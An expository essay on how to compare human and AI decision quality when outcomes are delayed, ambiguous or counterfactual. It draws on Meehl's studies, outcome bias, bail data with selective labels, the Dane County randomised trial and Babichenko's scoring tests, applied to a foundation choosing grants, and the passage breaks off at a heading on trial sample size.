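# Comparing human and AI decisions when outcomes are delayed, ambiguous or counterfactual

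## What a fair comparison of human and AI decisions requires

For about a century, researchers have compared human judgment with mechanical rules, nearly always by giving both the same cases, waiting for the results and counting which was right more often. They call the recorded result the criterion, and when it is a good one, the comparison takes little more than arithmetic.

Much of the work that organisations now think of handing to AI systems, such as setting a strategy, choosing a research direction or advising on policy, has no criterion for scoring decisions. The options can't all be listed beforehand, and nobody records a correct answer afterwards. Comparing a person with an AI on such work therefore requires measuring a proxy for the missing criterion and arguing that the proxy tracks what matters.

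Suppose a foundation funds 40 research projects a year out of 200 applications. A committee of experienced scientists now chooses them, and the director is considering having an AI system choose instead. The projects take about ten years to show results, and specialists disagree over what "impact" means. Nobody finds out what the rejected projects would have produced, because the foundation never runs them.

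### The design behind Meehl's result

In 1954 Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, published *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, a review of the studies that had compared professional judgment with a formula. Meehl called a prediction "clinical" if a person thought over the evidence and reached a conclusion, and "statistical" if a fixed procedure, such as an equation or a simple tally, combined the facts the same way every time.

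One of those studies, by Theodore Sarbin, is the cleanest example of the design. *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, a set of extracts from the book, describes how it compared predictions for 162 students who entered the University of Minnesota in 1939. A clerk put each student's high school rank and aptitude test score into an equation fitted on an earlier sample. Counsellors, most of them with doctorates, predicted the same students' grades using those two numbers as well as interest and personality inventories, an eight-page form, further test scores and an interview. The counsellors' predictions correlated with the university's grades at the end of the first term at 0.35 for men and 0.69 for women, and the equation's at 0.45 and 0.70.

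Meehl scored this as a tie. Four decades later, Grove and Meehl described the gap for men as significant in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (1996). On either reading, the additional information gave the counsellors no measurable advantage.

The comparison is fair because both sides judged the same students, the humans had at least as much information and still did no better, and the people who produced the criterion were not being compared. Other early studies failed to meet at least one of these conditions. In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess predicted how 3,000 Illinois parolees would fare by counting how many of 21 background factors were favourable or unfavourable for each one. According to Meehl, when two prison psychiatrists predicted success, they were right in 85% and 80% of cases, against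 76% for the tally. When they predicted failure, they were right in 30% and 51%, against 69%. But the psychiatrists could leave out cases they considered doubtful, while the tally had to cover everyone, so the percentages are based on different sets of people.

A 1941 study of electroshock therapy had a weaker criterion. Psychiatric staff predicted how patients would respond, and a staff meeting later judged how they had responded. Grove and Meehl suspected that the predictions had influenced the later judgments and made the psychiatrists look more accurate. A 30-item scale was still right about 90% of the patients who went into remission, while the psychiatrists were right about 52%. The suspected bias favoured the psychiatrists, so it does not undermine the finding that the scale did better, but it would have made the opposite finding worthless as evidence.

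Meehl counted 16 to 20 usable studies, depending on how strict the criteria were. In all but one, the statistical predictions were about as good as the clinical ones or better. A larger meta-analysis pooled 617 comparisons from 136 studies, on subjects from medical diagnosis to business bankruptcy. Grove and Meehl summarised it in 1996, and Grove, Zald, Lebow, Snitz and Nelson published it in full in 2000. The reviewers excluded comparisons in which the human and the formula judged different people, or in which only the human could decline to judge hard cases. They also required both sides to have the same information, or one side to have a subset of the other's. The formula never had more information than the human, and in most studies it had less.

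For each study, the reviewers took the median difference in accuracy and counted one method as more accurate only if the gap was at least as large as the one between 50% and 60% correct. In the 1996 summary, the formula was more accurate in 64 studies, the human was more accurate in 8, and the two were roughly even in 64. The eight studies favoring the human had nothing obvious in common, and Grove and Meehl attributed them to sampling error and the humans' extra data. Experience and professional training made little or no difference to how accurate people were relative to the formula.

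In nearly half the studies, the experts did about as well as the formulas, so "formulas beat experts" somewhat overstates these results. When the two tie, the argument for the formula is that it usually costs less. The results do rule out the belief that an expert who has more information than the formula will normally do better.

### What the design takes for granted

None of these studies concerned anything like the foundation's problem. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary’s Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, a theoretical account of why Meehl's finding holds, ties it to problems with a small set of possible outcomes, machine-readable data and evaluation on average. Language models have loosened the condition about data, since they can read a grant proposal as it stands. The conditions on the answers and the scoring are still there, and spelled out in full they come to five:

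- There are many similar cases. Burgess had 3,000 parolees, all facing much the same test. The foundation makes 200 yes-or-no calls a year, which sounds like plenty, but a vaccine trial and a theorem in number theory have little in common to average over.
- The answers form a fixed set. A parolee succeeds or fails. Dawes, in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, states the finding for a numerical criterion, such as a grade average, that one predicts from numerical variables. "Fund or decline" fits this mould. "Merge these two proposals and drop the second aim" does not, and it may be the most useful thing a good chooser comes up with.
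- Everyone accepts the criterion. Meehl himself noticed how little variety there was in what the early studies predicted: success in training, return to crime, and recovery from a major psychosis. All but one of the studies fell under those heads.
- The wait is short. Sarbin's took one term.
- The outcome does not depend on the choice. A counsellor who privately expects a student to fail does not thereby lower the grade. The foundation's choice largely determines whether there is a project at all.

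Statisticians have stated the same requirements more formally. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Human Decision Experiments*, which Jessica Hullman wrote with Alex Kale and Jason Hartline, breaks a decision problem into four parts (Hullman 2024): a state of the world that affects the payoff, a process that generates signals about that state, a set of actions, and a scoring rule. The rule scores the chosen action against the state that came about, so it can't produce a score if that state never becomes known.

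Hullman adds that the humans and the AI must know what problem they are solving. The three researchers reviewed 35 studies of AI-assisted decisions that claimed to have found biased behaviour. Only 6 had given participants enough information for even a perfectly rational agent to work out the best answer. In the rest, participants may have chosen badly, or they may have made different assumptions from the experimenter about what the task left out. The foundation could easily make this mistake. If the committee thinks its job is to avoid embarrassing failures, and the director instructs the AI to look for breakthroughs, the two lists will differ even if both sides are equally skilled.

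### Potential outcomes

Stating the assumption that outcomes do not depend on the choice requires some notation. Let d be the decision on a case, so that for the foundation d = 1 means "fund" and d = 0 means "decline". A potential outcome, written Y(d), is what would happen to the case under decision d. Every application has two potential outcomes, whichever decision the foundation makes. Y(1) is the good that would come of the application if the foundation funded it. Y(0) is the good that would come of it if the foundation declined, which may be well above zero because the team might find the money elsewhere. The benefit of funding is the difference, Y(1) − Y(0). Only the outcome under the decision actually made can ever be observed, and the other is called the counterfactual outcome.

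In Sarbin's study Y takes the same value whatever the counsellor or the clerk predicts, so a single grade can score both of them. The foundation has no such luck. Suppose the committee and the AI each pick 40 applications and agree on 25 of them. Those 25 cancel out of the comparison, and so do the applications that both would reject. What remains is 15 projects that only the AI would fund and 15 that only the committee would fund. Provided that no project's result depends on which others get money, then

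AI's total − committee's total = [sum of Y(1) − Y(0) over the AI's 15] − [sum of Y(1) − Y(0) over the committee's 15].

Suppose the foundation follows the committee. Y(1) is then missing for the AI's 15 projects and Y(0) for the committee's 15. Each of the 30 differences that matter therefore lacks one of its two terms, and agreement on the other 170 applications does not help.

Grove and Meehl answered a related objection, that clinicians want to change what happens to a patient, not just predict it. They replied that choosing a treatment already presupposes a prediction, because clinicians choose it believing it will make a good outcome more likely. That seems right, and it applies to grants as much as to therapy. But this prediction is about the difference between two potential outcomes, and counting correct and incorrect predictions checks only the one that occurred.

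### Delayed, ambiguous, counterfactual

A criterion can be missing because it is delayed, ambiguous or counterfactual. In simpler cases these problems occur separately, but the foundation has all three at once, which makes them easy to mistake for a single problem of uncertainty.

Delay is the only difficulty in judging a forecast of a country's population ten years from now. Waiting solves it, because the census office will publish a figure that nearly everyone will accept and that the forecast will not have altered. People who cannot wait can use an early measurement that predicts the later one, or past situations whose results are already known. The drawback of waiting, for the foundation, is that the AI system being judged will have been out of use for years by the time the result arrives.

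By contrast, a reader can compare two summaries of the same document immediately, and neither option has gone untried. Readers still disagree about which is better, because one wants brevity and another wants the caveats. The criterion is ambiguous, and waiting will not clarify it. It can help to agree on a definition of "better" in advance, or to use several raters and at least measure their disagreement. Relying on existing records does not avoid the problem. Helzner (2026), in *Evaluating AI Decisions Under Uncertainty*, discusses insurers' decisions about which claims need specialist handling, and points out that the "correct" label on an old claim may reflect one reviewer's opinion, a committee's compromise or local practice at the time.

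Bail is close to a purely counterfactual case. Whether a released defendant is arrested again is fairly definite and does not take a decade to observe, but a judge who keeps a defendant in jail never learns what that person would have done outside. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) addresses this problem, called selective labels because the decision determines which outcomes are recorded. Waiting longer or defining "arrest" more precisely cannot recover the missing outcomes. Estimating them requires either some randomness in who is released or an assumption about the people who were detained.

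Solving one of these problems leaves the others in place. If the foundation chose randomly among its borderline applications, it could fairly compare funded and unfunded projects of that sort, but it would still wait ten years for results and then argue about what counted as impact. If it settled on a definition of impact tomorrow, it still wouldn't know how the rejected projects would have turned out. If it simply waited, it would have ten-year results for the committee's 40 choices, but no agreed way to score them and no results for the 15 projects that only the AI chose. It therefore makes sense to check whether a substitute measure addresses delay, ambiguity or missing counterfactuals, because a method that handles delay well can be mistaken for a general solution.

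### A good bet that lost

Even a complete set of outcomes would be only a noisy sign of decision quality, which is how good a choice was given what the chooser could know at the time. Suppose a person with a steady job and no pressing debts is offered either $200 for certain or an 80% chance of $300. The gamble is worth $240 on average, so taking it is a good decision. It is still a good decision if the person ends up with nothing, which happens one time in five.

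How much luck affects the comparison depends on the number of tries. If one player always takes the gamble and another always takes the sure $200, the cautious player has a 20% chance of being ahead after one round, about 12% after ten independent rounds and about 2% after forty. Meehl's design needs many similar cases because luck averages out over a long run of them, but not in a single decision about strategy.

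The gamble comes from *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988), which tested whether people judge a decision separately from its outcome once they know the result. Baron and Hershey told the judges everything the decision maker had known, including the probabilities, and varied only the outcome. The outcome then adds no information about the quality of the choice, so it should not change the ratings.

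Ratings shifted with the outcome in all five experiments. In the first, 20 students rated medical decisions on a scale from −3 (inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). One physician chose a bypass operation that relieves pain and adds five years of life expectancy but kills 8% of patients. The average rating was 0.85 when the patient lived and −0.05 when the patient died. Across all the matched pairs of cases, students rated the decision higher after the good outcome 44% of the time and higher after the bad outcome 9% of the time. The experimenters later asked eight students whether outcomes should count. Seven said no and one was unsure, but those seven had shown the bias too. The sample was small, but Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) found the effect again in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, a preregistered replication with 692 people who, unlike the original students, did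 not each judge both versions of a case.

Baron and Hershey's third experiment used the $200 gamble and others like it, on a scale from −30 to 30. People rated the decision to gamble at 7.5 if it paid off and −6.5 if it did not. The outcome of the option not chosen also affected the ratings. People rated the decision to take the sure $200 at 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won. The experiment could test this only because a roulette wheel can show what the other option would have paid. Baron and Hershey note that in medicine the forgone outcome is usually unknown. The same is true of grants.

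Their last experiment is the closest to the foundation director's position, because it asked people to delegate. Students learned how a classmate had chosen between two decks of cards on behalf of both of them, then said whether they would let that classmate choose again. In one version, the classmate drew first from a deck of unknown composition and then switched to an ordinary deck, half red and half black. Switching was a slight mistake if the first draw won, since the win was evidence that the unknown deck was favourable, but it was sensible if the first draw lost. So the classmate who lost twice had reasoned better than the one who won twice. Yet among students who saw two wins, 13 became more willing to delegate and 1 became less willing. Among those who saw two losses, 3 became more willing and 12 less. An organisation that tries an AI system on a handful of choices and keeps it if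 they go well is doing much the same thing.

Outcomes are sometimes relevant, as Baron and Hershey acknowledge. If the judge does not know what the decision maker knew, a bad result is some evidence that the decision maker ignored a warning. A foundation director who understands little of the science is partly in this position and may have nothing better to go on. People can also learn the actual odds from the results of many similar decisions. But the fewer and more varied the decisions, the more any verdict based on their outcomes depends on luck. Luck also affects data meant for testing AI. Helzner notes that a historical dataset may mark routine handling of an insurance claim as correct because the claim never became serious, even if someone missed many warning signs in the file.

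Nobody has validated the committee either, so it should not keep the job merely because the AI is unproven. Grove and Meehl complained that clinicians refused, on ethical grounds, to use a formula from another clinic but never tracked how often their own judgments came true. Grove and Meehl advised having someone tally the hits and misses for a few hundred cases. The foundation cannot do this, because it would need years to fund a few hundred projects and another ten years to see the last of them through, and it would still not know how the rejected projects would have turned out.

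The foundation also cannot tell which of its members choose well. In another study that Meehl reviewed, fourteen counsellors predicted the grades of 543 students. Eleven were less accurate than a two-variable equation, and the other three beat it by no more than chance would explain. That comparison was possible because the students' grades were recorded. The foundation has no equivalent record and can judge its members only by their experience and standing. In the 136 studies, experience hardly helped people against the formula, but those tasks had a criterion, and whether the finding carries over to tasks without one is a separate question.

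## When only the result of the chosen option is seen

In New York City, a judge decides soon after an arrest whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail. Bail data show whether defendants turned up for their hearing only if they were released. Such data have "selective labels", because a label in machine learning is a recorded outcome and only some defendants have one.

If a judge released someone whom an algorithm would have jailed, the records show whether that person came back to court, and so which of the two was right. They can't show this if the judge jailed someone whom the algorithm would have released. Bail is still easier than most cases, because a defendant in jail can't skip court and only the outcome of release is in doubt, whereas with a grant the outcome of either choice can be missing.

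The older studies of experts and formulas had the same gap. Burgess's 3,000 parolees were all people the authorities had chosen to release. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) write that the founding work largely ignored selective labels, which makes it hard to tell how robust that work's evidence is.

### Judges of differing leniency

Some judges release more people than others, and Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017), in *The Selective Labels Problem*, used that fact to get round the missing outcomes. Their method is called contraction. Suppose two judges each hear 1,000 defendants, and the court's rota decides who hears which case, so that the two groups are alike. One judge releases 900 people and the other 800. The comparison then goes like this:

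1. Take the lenient judge's 900 released defendants. The records have an outcome for every one of them.
2. Rank the 900 with the algorithm and strike off the 100 it rates riskiest, as if it had jailed them.
3. Count how many of the remaining 800 failed to appear in court.
4. Set that number against the failures among the strict judge's 800.

If 144 of the 800 people the strict judge released failed to appear, compared with 120 of the 800 the algorithm released, then the algorithm chose the 100 extra people to detain better than the judge did. The comparison involves no guesses about missing outcomes, because the algorithm jailed some people whom a judge had released but released no one whom a judge had jailed.

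The method's main limit is that it tests the algorithm only on people whom the most lenient judge released. It can't test the algorithm at a higher release rate than that judge's, and it can't evaluate the algorithm's decisions about the 100 people whom the judge kept in jail, even if the algorithm would have released half of them.

Kleinberg and colleagues applied the idea to data on 758,027 defendants arrested in New York between 2008 and 2013 whose release a judge had to decide. They trained an algorithm on age, current charge and criminal record to predict failure to appear in court, the only risk that New York law allows judges to consider. Cases there go to whichever judge is working that day, and the researchers compared judges only within the same courthouse, month and day of the week.

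Judges released about 74% of defendants, and about 15% of those failed to appear. Among the 1% whom the algorithm rated riskiest, judges released nearly half, and 56% of those failed to appear. Stricter judges did not start by jailing the riskiest of the people whom lenient judges released, as we would expect if lenient judges knowingly released high-risk defendants because they believed jail should be rare. Judges in the second most lenient fifth could have made all their additional detentions from the riskiest 12% of defendants, but only a third came from that group.

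Stricter judges jailed 13 more defendants in every 100 than the most lenient fifth of judges did, and cut failures to appear by 18.7%. If they had jailed the extra defendants in order of predicted risk, starting with the highest, they could have achieved the same cut by jailing about 6 more in every 100, or a 32.9% cut by jailing all 13. Calculating these figures doesn't require guessing what jailed defendants would have done if released.

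In their better-known results, Kleinberg and colleagues estimated what would happen if the algorithm made every release decision, including releasing some people whom judges had jailed. They assigned those people the outcomes of released defendants with similar records. They found that the algorithm could cut failures to appear by about 25% with the same number in jail, or jail about 42% fewer people with no more failures. The calculation assumes that judges saw nothing important that the records leave out, such as a defendant's manner in court. The results were broadly similar under fairly extreme assumptions about such unseen facts. Kleinberg and colleagues also trained a second model to imitate the judges from the recorded facts, and it outperformed the real judges by a wide margin. What judges saw in the courtroom therefore seems to have made their decisions worse on balance, which makes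 the assumption easier to accept here than it would be elsewhere.

An algorithm can also predict one outcome better than a judge and still make worse decisions, if the judge was pursuing other goals as well. Kleinberg and colleagues call this omitted payoff bias. They tested two such goals, racial equity and preventing violent crime, and found that the algorithm could reduce the share of Black and Hispanic defendants in jail and cut every category of crime at the same time. They chose bail because the law gives the judge such a narrow job. In sentencing, a judge also weighs deterrence, retribution and remorse, which nobody records, so a better forecast of reoffending would not show that the judge had sentenced badly. Grants are much closer to sentencing than to bail. A committee may fund a mediocre project to keep a field alive or to train young scientists, so an AI system that predicts citations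 better than the committee may not make better funding decisions.

### Reweighting past decisions

Contraction needs several decision makers. With only one, the usual tool is inverse-probability weighting, which estimates how a policy would have done from decisions that somebody else made. Write Xᵢ for the recorded facts about case i, Dᵢ for the decision that the humans took, Yᵢ for the result, and π(Xᵢ) for the decision that the AI would have taken. Let p(Dᵢ | Xᵢ) be the probability that the humans make decision Dᵢ on cases with those facts. Then

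estimated average result under the AI = (1/n) × Σ 1{Dᵢ = π(Xᵢ)} × Yᵢ / p(Dᵢ | Xᵢ).

The term 1{Dᵢ = π(Xᵢ)} is 1 when the humans did what the AI would have done and 0 otherwise, so the formula keeps only the cases where the two decisions match. Dividing by the probability weights each of these cases to also represent similar ones where the humans chose differently.

Suppose the AI would fund all 20 applications of a certain kind. The committee funded 5 of them, and 2 succeeded. Each funded application is counted four times to represent all 20, so the estimate for the AI is 8 successes. This is right only if, among applications with the same recorded facts, the committee's reasons for choosing those 5 were unrelated to how they would turn out. If it chose applicants who made a good but unrecorded impression at interview, and such applicants do better, then 8 is too high.

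The formula fails if we add 10 applications from people with no publications, whom the committee never funds. The AI would fund all 10, but p is zero for them, so there are no funded cases to weight up. They contribute nothing to the sum, so a spreadsheet would show 8 successes out of 30 without any error message, as if all 10 had failed. The true number could be anywhere from 8 to 18.

The missing condition, which statisticians call overlap, is that the humans must have had some chance of making every choice the AI would make. A small chance helps little. If the committee funds one such application in a hundred, that project has to represent all hundred, and the whole estimate depends on how it went. De-Arteaga and colleagues argue that standard corrections for selection often fail under selective labels even when the records contain every relevant fact, in large part because experts consistently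 treat one kind of case the same way. They propose adding data that reflect what the experts consistently do, on the view that the consistency stems from expertise. This may be a sensible way to train a model, but it can't show whether the model beats the experts, because it assumes the experts were right.

Overlap is usually missing for open-ended tasks. If the AI proposes merging two applications and dropping an aim, or writes its own strategy, no past decision matches it and there is nothing to reweight. The method works best for an AI that mostly does what people already do, but people often consider using an AI because it might do something else.

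### Randomising the advice

A court can run an experiment instead of relying on historical accident. In many places the law requires a human to make the final decision, so the experiment can't let the AI decide some cases, but it can randomise whether the human sees the AI's advice. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, worked out what such an experiment can establish.

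A computer produces a recommendation for every case, and whether the judge sees it is randomized case by case. The judge either releases the defendant or imposes cash bail, and the researchers record whether each released defendant commits a new offence. Let Y(0) be 1 if the defendant would offend on release and 0 if not. A false negative is a released defendant who offends, and a false positive is a defendant who had to post bail but would not have offended on release. Researchers can count the false negatives but not the false positives, because false positives depend on a Y(0) that nobody saw.

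Suppose each arm of the experiment has 1,000 cases. Judges alone release 700 people, of whom 140 offend. Judges with AI advice release 720, of whom 130 offend. Let q be the share of defendants who would not offend if released. We don't know q, but it is the same in both arms, apart from sampling error, because cases were assigned at random. These defendants either went free or had to post bail. Those who had to post bail are the false positives, so their share of all cases is q minus the share who went free and did not offend.

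| | Judges alone | Judges with AI advice | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released, offended (false negatives) | 14% | 13% | −1 point |
| Released, did not offend | 56% | 59% | +3 points |
| Bail imposed, would not have offended (false positives) | q − 56% | q − 59% | −3 points |
| All errors | q − 42% | q − 46% | −4 points |

When one column is subtracted from the other, q drops out. From these figures q could be anything from 59% to 86%, so the judges alone might be wrong in 17% of cases or in 44%. The advice still lowers their error rate by 4 points either way. (With arms of this size the standard error on that difference is about 3 points, so a real court should not act on it yet.)

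The two kinds of error can be weighted differently. If a false positive is ℓ times as bad as a false negative, the change in this example is −1 − 3ℓ points. People who agree on the facts but disagree about values can each put in their own ℓ.

Randomising is not quite enough by itself. The advice must affect the defendant only through the judge's decision, a condition that fails if the judge announces the risk score in court and the defendant behaves differently as a result. Advice on one case must also not change how the judge handles the next, so Ben-Michael and colleagues used only first arrests. They point out that their definition of a correct decision uses Y(0) alone, a limit that matters more outside the courtroom. Requiring bail counts as right whenever the person would have offended on release, even if bail did nothing to prevent the offence. Under the same rule, a foundation's grant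 would count as right whenever the project succeeded, even if the project would have found the money elsewhere.

### The Dane County trial

Ben-Michael and colleagues apply the method to data from a real trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. The AI is a simple fixed formula called the Public Safety Assessment. It scores an arrestee using age and nine facts about criminal history, and a further rule turns the scores into a recommendation for cash bail or release. The analysis covers 1,891 first arrests, about 40% of the cases enrolled, so they present the results as an illustration, not as the trial's final findings. The judge decided 943 cases without the score and 948 with it.

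Seeing the score increased the judge's agreement with it by 5.6 percentage points but had no statistically significant effect on either kind of error. Ben-Michael and colleagues call the estimates relatively precise, but the study could still have missed a modest benefit. In *Supporting Information for Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues calculate that an experiment with 2,000 cases would detect a true difference of 5 points only 30% of the time.

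No defendant in the trial had a case decided by the formula alone, yet the same records say something about how it would have done. In an earlier version of the article, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) broke down the 943 cases that the judge decided without the score:

| Formula's recommendation | Judge's decision | Cases | Who was right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | Release | 510 | Both or neither, so they cancel |
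| Cash bail | Cash bail | 149 | Unknown, but both or neither, so they cancel |
| Cash bail | Release | 195 | The outcome shows it |
| Release | Cash bail | 89 | Nobody knows |

The only uncertainty in the comparison comes from the 89 people in the last row. If all of them would have offended on release, the judge was right about every one, and if none would have, the formula was. These two extremes set lower and upper limits on the difference between the formula's error rate and the judge's, and the limits are 2 × 89/943, or about 19 percentage points, apart. Randomisation narrows this range. The judge saw the score in the other arm and released more of a comparable group that the formula recommended releasing, so more of their outcomes are on record.

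These bounds were tight enough to show that the formula alone would produce substantially more false positives than the judge, meaning more people would post bail unnecessarily. The data could not show which would produce more false negatives. Which is better overall depends on ℓ. The judge is clearly better when a false positive counts at least 1.78 times as much as a false negative. The result is ambiguous at lower weights, and the formula was not clearly better at any weight Ben-Michael and colleagues tried, from one hundredth to one hundred.

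Another comparison in the supplement weakens the case for the judge. Ben-Michael and colleagues also tested the rule "never impose cash bail", which involves no judgment. It beats the judge once a false positive counts roughly twice as much as a false negative. So the people with the strongest reason to prefer the judge to the formula have almost as strong a reason to prefer releasing everyone. The trial establishes the error counts, and most of the remaining argument is about ℓ.

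The bounds work for any system whose decisions researchers can compute afterwards, including one that did not exist when the trial began. Ben-Michael and colleagues tried Llama 3, an open-weight language model that Meta released in 2024. They told it to act as a judge in Dane County, gave it the same inputs as the formula, and asked for a decision with reasons. It was harsher than the judge, with substantially more false positives and a higher error rate overall, while the difference in false negatives was generally not significant. This is weak evidence about language models in general. The model is old, it had no access to what the judge saw and heard in court, and the researchers told it to weigh unnecessary jail against new offences without saying how much each should count. Changing a sentence in the prompt might have made its decisions more lenient. Anyone could repeat the test on the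 same cases with a current model, at almost no cost.

The bounds are narrow only when the human and the AI mostly agree. The supplement by Ben-Michael and colleagues includes a second application, to 3,521 offenders in Pennsylvania. For 27% of them, a statistical tool predicted no rearrest but a judge had sent them to prison, and there was no randomised second arm. The range for the difference in error rates was therefore about 53 percentage points wide, and it included zero for every system compared with the judges.

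### An adviser whose advice is never tried

All these methods are limited to the outcomes of past decisions. *Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals* (Babichenko, 2026) asks whether an unlimited supply of such outcomes would be enough to tell which of two parties is better informed. A decision maker and an adviser face a long series of choices. In every round each picks an option, but only the decision maker's pick is carried out, and only its result is seen. One of the two knows everything the other knows and more, and an outsider must work out which one from the picks and the results. Babichenko has in mind a government and its opposition, but the setup fits the foundation's committee and an AI adviser just as well.

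If both simply pick what they think best, the answer is no. Suppose a safe option always pays 2, and a risky one pays either 3 or 1, so that the risky one is the better choice whenever its chance of paying 3 is above one half. Babichenko constructs two worlds that leave identical records:

| Share of rounds | What the outsider sees | Chance that risky pays 3, if the adviser knows more | Chance that risky pays 3, if the decision maker knows more |
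|---|---|---|---|
| One third | Both pick safe | 0% | 40% |
| One third | Decision maker picks safe, adviser picks risky | 80% | 40% |
| One third | Both pick risky, which pays 3 in 80% of rounds | 80% | 80% |

In the middle row, the adviser is right in one world and wrong in the other. The risky option never goes ahead in those rounds, so the results contain no evidence about its chances, and adding more rounds would not change that.

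Babichenko then supposes that both parties care about nothing except winning the outsider's verdict, and here, surprisingly, the situation improves. The outsider announces a scoring test, which is a rule that gives each round a number based on the two picks and the result. If the average comes out above zero the decision maker wins, and if it comes out below zero the adviser does. For n options and a result u, always a positive number, the test that works is

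score = u if the two picks match, and −u/(n − 1) if they differ,

with ties going to the decision maker. The two must pick simultaneously. The decision maker then wants to match and the adviser wants to avoid a match, as in the children's game of matching pennies, except that the stakes depend on the option that the decision maker takes.

An example with two options, one worth 3 and the other worth 1, shows why this reveals who knows more. Suppose the adviser knows which is which and the decision maker doesn't. The adviser names the option worth 1. Half the time the decision maker takes it too and scores 1, and half the time the decision maker takes the other and scores −3. The decision maker therefore averages −1 a round and can't do better without knowing more, so the adviser wins. If the decision maker is the one who knows more, they can pick each option with a probability inversely proportional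 to its expected value. Their average score is then zero whatever the adviser does, which counts as a win because ties go to the decision maker.

The adviser in that example won by recommending the worse option, which left the public worse off. The decision maker's safe strategy is no better for the public, because it picks the best option least often. If both parties know that one option is worth 9 and the other 1, the decision maker picks the better one only one time in ten.

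Babichenko proves that no scoring test can avoid this problem when there are two options. A test that always identifies the better-informed party can't also guarantee more than half of the value the decision maker could have obtained, and tossing a coin would guarantee half. The proof requires a safe option and a risky one. Suppose the safe option pays 100, and the risky one pays 1,000,000 with probability p and 1 otherwise.

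1. Suppose both parties know exactly the same things. The average score must then be zero. If it favoured one side, that side would go on winning after the other learned some small extra fact, and the test would pick the wrong party.
2. The decision maker must behave differently when the risky option is better than when the safe one is. Otherwise a decision maker who couldn't tell the two situations apart could play the same way in both and still tie with an adviser who could.
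3. These two conditions, together with the need to avoid disastrous choices, force the scores into the matching-pennies pattern, so the decision maker has to randomise. Fix the score at 1 when both pick safe. Let L(p) be the decision maker's expected loss from picking risky when the adviser picks safe. For the average to be zero, the decision maker must pick risky with probability 1/(1 + L(p)).
4. At p = 1% the risky option is worth about 10,000 against 100, so almost all the value comes from picking it. To get more than about half, the decision maker must pick risky more than about half the time, which requires L(1%) to be below about 1.
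5. At p = 0 the risky option is worth 1 against 100. Now the decision maker must pick safe more than about half the time, which requires L(0) to be above about 1.
6. L is an average over the possible results, so its graph is a straight line in p, and it can't fall below zero anywhere between p = 0 and p = 1. A line like that can't drop noticeably between 0 and 1%. So L(0) and L(1%) are nearly equal, and the two requirements can't both hold by any real margin. Replacing 100 with larger and larger numbers, and adjusting the rest to match, shrinks the margin to nothing.

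The problem is worse if one party sees the other's choice first, as is usual with oppositions and advisers. Then no scoring test can identify the better-informed party in every case, even if bad decisions are acceptable. Such a test would need an average score that changes sign exactly where one option overtakes the other in value. But the score can use only the chosen option's result, which is not enough to locate the point where the two options are equal.

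Babichenko found one exception, in which the decision maker chooses between a safe option and a risky one after hearing from an adviser. The test uses the adviser's regret in the rounds where the decision maker takes the risk. A better-informed decision maker wins by taking the risky option whenever the adviser is wrong about it. This includes taking risks it knows are bad, to show that the adviser was wrong to recommend them. The exception disappears if the decision maker goes first, because an adviser who knows that the safe choice was a mistake cannot prove it.

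Babichenko calls it extreme to assume that the parties care only about winning the verdict, and real committees do care about more than that. But even in the honest case at the start, the outsider can't tell from the records which party is better informed. The negative results also depend on the outsider using only a fixed score for each round, and Babichenko gives several ways around them. The outsider could apply the test only in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, which become ever rarer, and reward good results in all the others. If the parties pick simultaneously, this almost certainly identifies the better-informed one, with almost no loss in long-run results. Both parties could instead forecast the result of whatever option the decision maker takes, and the one with the smaller squared errors would win. Or they could take turns deciding, so that each builds up a record of real results.

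### What the foundation could arrange

The foundation could meet some of the conditions for these methods with modest changes to its review process. Contraction requires several choosers who see similar cases but differ in leniency. The foundation could randomly divide its 200 applications among four panels of 50 and let one panel fund 20 while the other three share the remaining 20 grants. The AI would then rank the generous panel's 20 projects, and the foundation would compare the AI's top few with the projects a stricter panel chose. The logic is the same as in New York, but with 20 projects instead of several hundred thousand defendants.

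The funder could randomise advice as Dane County did, by showing the committee the AI's assessment of a random half of the applications. This design requires that advice on one application not affect the decision on another. With a fixed budget it can, because funding one more application means funding one fewer elsewhere. Giving each half its own 20 grants and its own committee would fix most of this problem.

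Simultaneous picks are easy to arrange too, since the committee and the AI can submit sealed lists. Getting enough rounds is harder. Babichenko gives a version of the first test that stops after a fixed number of rounds T, but if the adviser knows more, the proof's guarantee holds only when T is at least 16/δ⁴, where δ is the adviser's average advantage in points per round. The guarantee therefore requires 256 rounds, a little over a year of applications, if the advantage is half a point, and 160,000 rounds if it is a tenth of a point.

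The methods require a fixed set of options, which no arrangement of panels and lists can supply. "Fund or decline" is such a set, so the methods apply to that decision in principle. They can't evaluate an AI that rewrites the proposals or suggests a field in which nobody has applied. They also take the recorded outcome as given, so the foundation would have to decide what counts as success before using any of them, and then wait to see whether it occurs. Babichenko expects delay to make an outsider's task even harder.

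Two steps still look worthwhile. First, the foundation could keep track of the teams it turns down. Their later work is mostly public and shows what applicants achieve without the grant, which is half of the missing information. Second, the foundation could hold a lottery where the two lists disagree. In the example, the committee and the AI agree on 25 projects, which leaves 15 grants and 30 disputed applications. Drawing 15 of the 30 at random gives each an even chance of funding, so overlap holds for every application that the comparison depends on. Each year, the foundation would see seven or eight of the AI's disputed choices funded and seven or eight declined, and likewise for the committee's.

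## Field trials, sample size and early indicators

The direct way to get the missing outcomes is to let the AI make some of the decisions. The organisation assigns cases at random to the AI or to people, carries out both sets of decisions, and waits for the results. This design randomises who decides, whereas the Dane County trial randomised only whether the judge saw the advice.

The foundation could randomly split each year's 200 applications into two pools of 100, then let the committee choose 20 from one pool and the AI choose 20 from the other. The pools differ only by chance, so a lasting gap between the two sets of grants must be due to who chose them. Unlike reweighting past decisions, this design can test an AI that rewrites the proposals in its pool, because the rewritten projects go ahead.

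### How many grants a trial needs

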